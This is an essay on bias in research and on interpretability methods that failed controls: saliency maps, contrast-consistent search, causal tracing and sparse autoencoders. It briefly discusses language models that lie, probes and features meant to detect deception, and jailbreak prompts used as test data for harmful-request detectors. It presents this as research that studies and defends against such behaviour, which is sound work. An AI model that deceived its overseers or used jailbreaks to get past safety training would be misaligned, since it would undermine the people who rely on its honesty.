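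Other comparisons between trials have given mixed results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four of them and found no difference (a ratio of 1.01), but those comparisons had mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones and counted trials with unclear blinding as unblinded. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* found that effects in oral health were 0.19 standard deviations larger when trials did not blind both patients and assessors. A broader review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found low-certainty evidence from comparisons between trials that unblinded assessors may exaggerate benefits, and moderate-certainty evidence from comparisons within trials that they probably do.

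The comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowing the treatment can change an assessor's judgement, since almost everything else stays the same. They are less useful for estimating how much bias there is in medicine generally. Researchers may be most likely to add a second, blinded assessor when they suspect that the first will be biased, so the average from these trials would overestimate the bias in ordinary ones. The two assessors may also work differently, for instance if one examines the patient and the other sees only photographs. MetaBLIND gives reason to doubt that removing blinding adds a predictable amount to a trial's result, but it does not show that unblinded assessors are impartial.

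Patients also hope that a treatment will work. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites an analysis in which patients who knew which treatment they had received exaggerated its benefit by 0.56 standard deviations when they reported their own outcomes. For symptoms such as pain, expecting relief may also change what the patient feels, so the difference may not all be an error of judgement.

### Seventy-one teams and one set of data

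Researchers can also influence a result through how they analyse the data. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which 71 teams of social scientists used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the 158 researchers on these teams had said whether they wanted immigration laws tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

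The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. A positive estimate means immigration increases support. Borjas and Breznau call these raw differences small. When they adjusted for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines, the gap grew to 0.085, about two thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates. Most of the gap came from combinations of five choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals.

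The original analysis of the experiment had found no such link, but it adjusted for the teams' modelling choices. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hid the effect, because the researchers' views influenced their results through those choices. Borjas and Breznau also adjusted for how strongly the teams had believed the hypothesis beforehand, and the gap remained. This second adjustment is an attempt to separate what researchers wanted from what they expected, which the forecasting and blinding studies could not do.

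However, the finding may not hold, because Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, say that it depends on a coding error. The adjustment for disciplines put some teams in categories of their own, where they had no other team to be compared with, so they dropped out of the estimate. This effectively removed four teams, with 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the error, the gap was no longer statistically significant. In their wider check, quoted in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, 81 of 84 versions of the analysis found no significant link.

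Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is false and that nothing needs correcting. Their original article included a wider check, in which 88 per cent of 883 versions showed a link at a looser threshold of significance. But they built those versions from the choices already in their own tables, while Auspurg and Brüderl deliberately avoided the choices they were criticising, so each team's count depends on which versions that team thought reasonable.

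Both sides accept that there is little sign of a link between researchers' politics and their estimates before the adjustments, and only nine teams were anti-immigration. A result that depends on four teams is weak evidence that politics affected the estimates, though so small a sample can't rule out a link either. It is also unclear which answer each team wanted. A reader of the blog post points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare, so they would be hoping for the supposedly anti-immigration result.

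Borjas and Breznau describe an older experiment that gives firmer evidence about scientists, although it concerns reviewing rather than analysis. Abramowitz and colleagues randomly assigned psychologists one of two manuscripts that differed only in their conclusion. One reported that student activists who had occupied a campus building had higher well-being than other students, and the other reported lower well-being. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists came out better. They may have found that conclusion more plausible as well as more welcome. Bastardi and colleagues recruited would-be parents whose beliefs and wishes conflicted, but this experiment did not select participants that way.

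Expectation can bias an analysis even when the researcher isn't hoping for a particular result. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, gave applicants for research jobs a programming task and randomized whether a simple coding mistake would lead to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected. They had no obvious reason to want either result, but they still checked selectively, as a hopeful researcher might.

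### What carries over to younger fields

The blinding evidence applies most directly to newer fields such as interpretability. A researcher who judges by eye whether an explanation of a neural network is convincing, knowing that her own method produced it, is in much the same position as an unblinded assessor. We have no reason to expect the bias to be the same size, but blinding is often easier than in medicine. A colleague can remove the labels from a set of explanations, mix in some from a simpler method and ask her to rate them all. In medicine, patients may work out from side effects which treatment they received and tell the assessor. Written explanations avoid this problem, though their style may still reveal which method produced them.

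Medicine is an imperfect model. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined 258 trials from four leading medical journals. In 152 of them, at least some patients or staff knew who was receiving which treatment, and blinded outcome assessment was uncommon even in those trials.

The forecasting evidence is harder to apply to a young field. A trial investigator can look up how often similar trials have succeeded, and she usually has to register her main outcome before she has results. A young field has few finished attempts to count, and its researchers may not agree on what success would be. They could be more optimistic than trial investigators without anyone being able to tell, because a researcher whose method fails on one measure can reasonably propose another.

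Averaging many teams' results does not cancel a bias that most of them share. Borjas and Breznau note in City Journal that about half of the researchers in the immigration experiment wanted looser laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. They warn that a scientific consensus can be biased. If almost everyone in a field wants the same methods to work, comparing the researchers with one another would not reveal the bias, but comparing blinded with unblinded ratings still could.

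Young fields that work with computers do have one advantage, because repeating an experiment can take days instead of years, but only if researchers release what others need. In the cancer replication project, the data needed to calculate the original effect size were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments.

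## Early interpretability findings that failed a control

Interpretability researchers can often test a finding by running the same model again with one thing changed. Before 2025, such tests changed how researchers interpreted the results of three influential techniques: mapping which parts of an image a classifier uses, probing for what a language model represents as true, and locating where a model stores a fact. All of these tests were possible with the technology available when the techniques first appeared.

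### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's classification. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much a small change to each pixel would change the network's score for a label such as "bird". Gradient maps look noisy, and researchers developed many alternatives. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values while working backwards through the network.

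*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) says that "much hope rests" on explanation methods, which might help people satisfy regulators, find faults in a model or reveal its biases. But researchers had often chosen among the methods by how good the pictures looked. A saliency map that outlines a bird seems to explain why the network answered "bird", and someone who expects the network to rely on the bird has little reason to ask what else could have produced the outline.

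Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The gradient maps changed substantially, as did those from a method called GradCAM. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

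Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge how much randomising the model's layers had changed them. In maps made with a method called integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many layers, but the positive and negative values had been scrambled. When the signs were taken into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

The test settles whether a map depends on what the network has learned, at least for the images and network tested. If the map looks the same after the learning has been removed, a convincing picture is equally probable whether or not the network has learned to recognise birds, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's credence. But the test cannot show that a map is correct, because a method that turned the network's weights into meaningless dots would also pass.

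Adebayo and colleagues said that methods that fail the randomisation test are unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model or its training data, and called their paper a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". A later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), leaves out the qualification about tasks and says that such methods can't effectively help users understand a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes a pass, meaning low similarity after randomisation, to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which the test cannot establish.

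Whether a method fails a control can also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. In a photograph with one prominent object, a good explanation and an edge detector may pick out many of the same pixels, so the original test may have been unfair to Guided Backpropagation.

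Weight randomisation is now a routine check, and the systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes it among the standard measures. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applied it to a new method because the maps resembled the output of an edge detector. Across 100 images, the regions selected with the trained network and with one with random weights overlapped by only about 4 per cent. In October 2026, *GNN-VIEW* used the check on explanations of an Earth-system model's output for Hurricane Laura.

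Researchers still disagree about how to score the randomisation test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), two measures conflicted for one method's maps after full randomisation. The maps had a similarity of 0.96 by one measure, which looks like a clear failure, but the most highlighted tenth of the image overlapped by only 11 per cent, about what chance would give. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites earlier work showing that some similarity scores stay deceptively high because structure from the image survives the randomisation. This is a legitimate reason to doubt some failures, but it also gives researchers a plausible excuse when their own method fails. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a correlation of about 1.00 for one of its new methods after randomising three layers, mentions the test's known shortcomings, and treats the result as one diagnostic among others. *Local Additive Feature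 Attribution* (2026) is stricter and treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for calling something an explanation.

### A direction for truth

Language models can output falsehoods because they reproduce human mistakes, or because people reward answers that merely look right. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) hoped to avoid this problem by extracting a model's knowledge from its internal activity. If the method worked, it might detect lies even about questions that no person could check.

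The usual tool would be a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, but training one requires the right answers. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does not need them. It writes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It records the model's activity for each version, then subtracts the average activity for all versions with the same answer, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then searches for a direction, a weighted sum of the activity values, that can be converted into a probability that a version is true.

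If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, the search minimises the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises hedging, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two 0.5s give 0.25, and two 0.9s, which would mean the statement and its negation are both probably true, give 1.45.

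Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any general preference for one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, while a probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7 per cent. These averages exclude a sixth model, which had already trained on most of the datasets. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. They argued that CCS works because truth has a consistency that few other features of a language model are likely to share.

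In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as an even number of letters, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has it, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible. A low loss is therefore no evidence by itself that a probe has found truth. But the proof shows only that such probes exist, and a linear probe might be unable to count letters.

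The researchers therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They gave a large language model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels had done well on the unmodified reviews. With the extra words, their accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and many runs of CCS instead identified the added word perfectly.

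In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character named Alice, and the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review's. In another, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers to questions about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs then predicted her wrong answer for a new company, though the two simpler methods stayed accurate.

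Some of these prompts are artificial. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes might track only whether the same word appears twice, rather than Alice's opinion. Their summary that existing methods "do not discover knowledge" is too strong for the ordinary prompts, on which the methods usually gave the right answer. The experiments do show that CCS can find whichever feature is most prominent, and someone who lacks the right answers cannot easily tell whether that feature is truth.

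The original results already hinted at this. Burns and colleagues had also tried using the direction along which the paired versions differed most, ignoring consistency, and this was right 70.1 per cent of the time. The loss function improved on that by only about one percentage point. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is prominent inside models and so easy to find. Farquhar and colleagues, like an earlier critic, Emmons, took such results as a sign that the consistency requirement contributes very little. Both interpretations fit the result, but the second removes the main reason to think that the direction represents truth.

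Burns and colleagues were careful in other respects: they called their work an initial step, asked in what sense CCS was finding truth, and said they had not tested it on models that were lying. A footnote adds that correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had much the same effect as wrong ones, so the prompt may have confused the model instead of misleading it. Later descriptions are often bolder. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to repair the method, says that CCS "extracts the latent knowledge" in a model, although it points out the unstated assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the subtraction. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still describes CCS as a way to extract "latent factual beliefs".

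In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found that CCS was about 99 per cent accurate on simple statements about which country a city is in, but close to chance on two harder datasets. On one of these, which asked about causes and effects, the most prominent direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant, and the second most prominent predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Schouten and Bloem's version of the method ranks many directions at once, so researchers can see when their paired sentences differ in more than one way and a probe may therefore be unreliable.

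CCS did worse at getting the truth out of a model when Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested it in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, the answers from CCS and nearly every other method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. CCS coped surprisingly well when its training examples were all incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. But no method was reliable across the tests, and Canavan and colleagues warn that failures could go unnoticed in real use, because nobody would have the right answers to compare. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a newer technique, which did no better than guessing when the "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun, a preference the model had no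 way to know. CCS is still in use, and AI agents doing alignment research in 2026 returned to it.

### Where a model stores a fact

If researchers knew where a language model stored a fact, they might be able to correct it there without retraining the model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for this location using a method they called causal tracing. In this method, researchers run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The first run is normal. In the second, they add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one piece of internal activity from the first run, at one word and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that activity must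 carry information about the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one middle layer's activity at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's MLP, a module that processes each word position separately. Attention, which moves information between positions, contributed much less.

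Meng and colleagues then used a technique called ROME to insert a false fact by changing the weights of a single MLP. In 7,500 tests on one model, the false answer became more probable than the true one almost every time, and for 96 per cent of reworded prompts. On average, the edits worked best in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, which matched the tracing results. The researchers concluded that they had an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

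Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison this conclusion needed by checking individual facts. Causal tracing places different facts in different layers. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, editing layer 6 should work better for facts that tracing finds there than for facts it finds elsewhere. Across 652 facts in a model called GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success in layer 6 was −0.13, slightly in the wrong direction, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

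One reason for the weak correlation is that the edits nearly always worked. Their average success score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This also undermines the original argument, because if an edit would have succeeded almost anywhere, its success at the traced layer is very little evidence of where the fact was. The correlation was also weak for other editing methods and measures of success. Hase and colleagues then tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, but tracing explained at most about 3 per cent more of the variation.

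Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, which is hard to reconcile with treating a successful edit as confirmation of where a fact is stored. They also described ROME as a tool for studying models, suited to changing one fact at a time, and said they had not examined logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) still cites successful edits at the traced location as experimental support for the idea that these modules store facts, although Hase and colleagues had questioned that inference a year earlier.

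Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while producing an answer, which is a different question from where to intervene. They credit it with revealing the role of the MLPs at the end of the subject's name. Their experiments used only short English prompts and two models, neither with more than 6 billion parameters.

Even the traced location can be unstable. When *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) worded a prompt about the Eiffel Tower in three ways, tracing placed "Paris" in layers 16, 12 and 20. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) accepts the criticism and chooses layers from gradients instead. Some evidence does favor tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 between tracing scores and editing success across the layers of one model, but only 0.33 in another. In *Localizing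 and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), layers with stronger tracing effects also gave better edits. These results concern averages for whole layers, so they can be right even if tracing reveals nothing useful about an individual fact.

Some papers still choose layers by tracing, including *Moir* (2026). *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared traced layers with a model's last three, and the traced layers did better on four of five measures. But the last layers are an easy baseline to beat, since the final layer was the one place where ROME had done poorly in GPT-J. A fixed early or middle layer would be a stronger baseline. Hase and colleagues found that such a layer was still the better choice even on the task where tracing helped most.

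## Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who use causal tracing or contrast-consistent search have already decided what to look for, such as a particular fact or a direction for truth. By 2023 some interpretability researchers hoped for a method that would list a model's concepts without anyone guessing them first. Their leading candidate was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that, ideally, people can understand.

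### One neuron, many concepts

Concepts are hard to find in individual neurons, the obvious place to look, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An older image model had a neuron that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A researcher learns very little from knowing that such a neuron is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls these mixed responses one of the roadblocks to understanding what happens inside networks.

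Both groups suspected the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction, rather than its own neuron. This can work because most features are rare. A passage seldom contains both Korean text and a DNA sequence, so the two features can share neurons with little confusion.

### How the method works

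An SAE tries to undo the sharing. Its first layer, the encoder, turns the model's activity x into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Its second layer, the decoder, has a direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to produce a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts both layers to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

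The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that encourages sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

Suppose the model's activity consists of just two numbers, 3 and 4. Two features that point along the axes can reproduce it exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature that points in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can reproduce it with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If this pattern is common, training will favour the single feature. (Every direction here has a length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.)

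The training objective of a sparse autoencoder does not measure meaning. Researchers were betting that the directions that best reproduce the model's activity with only a few active at a time would also be the concepts the model uses.

### Readable features in small and large models

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first tried to build models without superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several things. They then trained SAEs on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and concentrated on a set of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the data, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. Forcing features to a high value made the model produce text that matched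 the features' descriptions.

The researchers had picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to analyse, so they also checked a wider sample. One of them scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. As an author of the paper, he may have wanted the features to score higher, but blinding made it harder for him to favour them.

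Bricken and colleagues also ran a control similar to the weight randomisation that had exposed flaws in some saliency maps. They shuffled the language model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that the trained model had a richer structure than the text alone could explain. They based this on inspecting the features, which is weaker evidence than a blind score. Neel Nanda, who was not part of the team, trained an SAE on a similar model and reported that the core results seemed to replicate.

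Many people doubted that a method tested on a one-layer toy model would work on a large one. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. The largest SAE had 34 million features. About 65 per cent were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million. The SAEs accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in activity at the model's middle layer.

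One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they set a feature for unsafe code to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a program with a security flaw that it normally avoided. Experiments like this show that a feature can affect behaviour, but not how much it contributes at ordinary strengths.

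Features also revealed some of the model's intermediate steps. When asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model answered "Sacramento", and the features that contributed most to the answer included ones for Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on that prompt, and just three of the ten most active features were among the ten that contributed most. Someone who looked only at the most active features would have missed most of the reasoning. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and say that they found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

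### "Engineering rather than science"

Anthropic made the boldest claim from 2023 in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, its announcement of the first paper. The company wrote that it felt, for the first time, that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". It also hoped the work would eventually let people "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside".

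The paper supports only part of this. It says that much of the field's agenda now depended on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", but also that the researchers were to some extent "wandering in the dark", because they had no systematic way to tell whether they were extracting good features. That is a scientific problem, and a larger SAE does not solve it. The researchers also expected another fundamental barrier even if SAEs worked perfectly, since someone would still have to turn a huge number of small findings into an understanding of the whole model.

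Anthropic therefore read slightly too much into the evidence in its announcement, though it presented the claim as a feeling and limited it to the next obstacle. By the time of the 2024 paper, Anthropic's engineers had scaled the method up to a commercial model, but Templeton and colleagues still lacked what they called a "gold-standard method" for judging the result. They used the training loss as a stand-in and said they had little confidence that it was the best one.

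Both the blind scores and automated tests supported the 2023 paper's main finding, that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. In the automated tests, a language model used descriptions of features to predict their behaviour. But neurons were an easy baseline, because the project began from the observation that they are hard to interpret.

In the 2024 paper, the researchers separated their hopes from their findings unusually clearly. They hoped that such features might one day reliably show whether a model was lying, or help stop it from assisting with biological weapons. They had found features that responded to deception, power-seeking and flattery, and strengthening these features changed the model's output. But they warned that a model can represent the concept of lying without lying, and wrote that "the present work does not show that any features are actually useful for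 safety". People who took the paper as evidence that Anthropic could detect deception drew a conclusion that the researchers had explicitly rejected.

### Google DeepMind's test

By 2025 Nanda was running the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The team had invested heavily in SAEs and had released a large public collection of them, GemmaScope. So it had strong reason to want the method to succeed when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues set out to test it.

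The researchers could not check an SAE's features against the right answers, since nobody knows what a language model's true features are, or even whether it has any. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious aims such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something useful possible. So they looked for a task that people cared about for its own sake and on which they thought SAEs might outperform other methods.

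They chose to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. Some of these prompts contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

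One detector was a linear probe that used all of the model's activity at one layer. The others used only one or a few SAE features. The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well as the SAE probes on familiar kinds of prompt. They thought the SAE probes might do better on unfamiliar kinds, because a classifier that relies on a few clean concepts has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

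The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No single SAE feature could even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts, but their scores fell more than the linear probe's on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

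It is less clear how badly the SAE probes did. Smith and colleagues describe their performance on unfamiliar prompts as "distinctly worse" in the summary, but the detailed results show that only a small gap generally remained once a probe had five or more features. The linear probe also scored 0.999, so the SAE probes could hardly have done more than tie with it. The team had said that coming close would count in the SAEs' favour if they worked in a different enough way.

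In another experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity instead of the activity itself. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. This result is harder to explain away because the probe could use every feature, so the loss came from information the SAE had discarded rather than from limiting the probe to a few features.

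The researchers were disappointed by their first results and suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they retrained them on chat data. The retraining closed only about half the gap between the best single feature and the linear probe. Checking a result only when it is unwelcome can bias the conclusion, but here the extra check gave the SAEs another chance to succeed, which makes their failure more convincing.

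The SAEs were useful for preparing the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmful training examples contained no questions. The team removed this and similar clues, which probably helped the linear probe too, since it might otherwise have learned them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the comparison against SAEs, but they also cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who had found such clues with simpler methods.

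Other groups were getting similar results. According to Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many datasets and found that SAE probes did better only rarely, mainly when the labels were very unreliable or possibly when data was scarce. Farrell and colleagues got negative results using SAEs to make models forget information, as did Wu and colleagues using them to steer models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes were better than SAEs at detecting deception. However, an Anthropic team found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology.

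The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, at least for a while. It said SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" soon and plausibly never would be, and guessed that the field had invested too much in them. It also said that SAEs were not useless, that other people should keep working on them, and that no single negative result was strong evidence.

### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

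Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs in his own work, objected that the task did not test the original hope for SAEs, which was that they would break a model's activity down completely into clear concepts. He thought that even an SAE that did this perfectly might not produce probes that worked better on unfamiliar prompts. In his view, the experiment instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought the arguments for that idea had always been rather weak, and that its failure counted against interpretability in general more than against SAEs.

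Marks was arguing that a good SAE would have been nearly as likely as a bad one to do badly in this comparison, which would make the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule close to 1. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may depend on the values of whoever labelled the prompts. But Marks's objection applies less well to the reconstruction experiment, because a complete breakdown of the activity should not lose information that a probe can use.

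Nanda replied that he "did not make such a drastic update solely off" this experiment. Several attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks had failed. Researchers had also found faults in the SAEs themselves, such as missing features and features that often failed to respond when they should. The few successes seemed niche or contrived to him, and he thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for them should not be so hard. He admitted that presenting this broader change of mind together with one experiment that had contributed to it was awkward, and that the experiment was more emotionally salient.

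Weak evidence can add up in this way, but only to the extent that the pieces are independent. Suppose someone gives SAEs a 50 per cent chance of transforming the field, then sees five disappointing results, each of which favours the pessimistic view by only 1.5 to 1. If the results are independent, the ratios multiply to about 7.6 to 1, and her credence falls to about 12 per cent. If the results overlap so much that they count as only two independent ones, it falls to about 31 per cent. The real results did overlap somewhat. For example, Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

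Marks accepted many of these reasons but drew some different conclusions from them. He argued that when a simple method does a job as well as an SAE, this often shows that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought. He did not count a linear probe as interpretability if researchers use it only to classify prompts and learn nothing from the direction it finds.

Marks also described a test he considered fairer, in which a person looks at the features a classifier relies on and removes those that should be irrelevant. He and his colleagues had used this approach to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any data labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that the approach would succeed on harder problems, though he still thought few other methods could even attempt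 them.

The two sides turned out to be closer than they had first appeared. Marks had never expected a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, and was content to use SAEs for "fancy clustering" with some connection to how the model works. But he conceded that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a step towards such a list, and that those people probably did need to revise their views substantially.

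### What is left when the learning is removed

Neither side in that exchange could say what a good SAE should have found. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by generating data with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each data point. Then they trained four leading types of SAE on the data, and configured each one with the correct number of features and the number usually active.

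In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. This could be a serious weakness for safety research, where the most important features may be rare.

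When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while one of the other SAEs found 3 out of 3,200, so the failure depends on the SAE's design. The invented features also occurred independently of one another, unlike the concepts in real text. The experiment still shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data well without finding the features that generated it.

Researchers don't know the true features of a real model, so they have to use controls, which differ in what they remove. Shuffling the weights in the 2023 paper removed what the language model had learned but still let the SAE train. According to Korznikov and colleagues, a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues found that SAEs find features even in randomly initialised models. This need not contradict the 2023 result, because a random network still carries information about its input words, so an SAE can find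 features for individual words. But it does mean that a readable feature is not enough to show that the model has learned a concept.

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the trained language model and limiting what the SAE could learn. In one version they fixed the direction of every feature at random, so the SAE learned only when to use each one. In another they fixed what each feature responded to, apart from a threshold, and let the SAE learn the directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. If the usual tests measure how well an SAE has discovered a model's concepts, a normal SAE should easily beat all three.

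On one common type of SAE, the margins were small:

| Test | Normal SAE | Best restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

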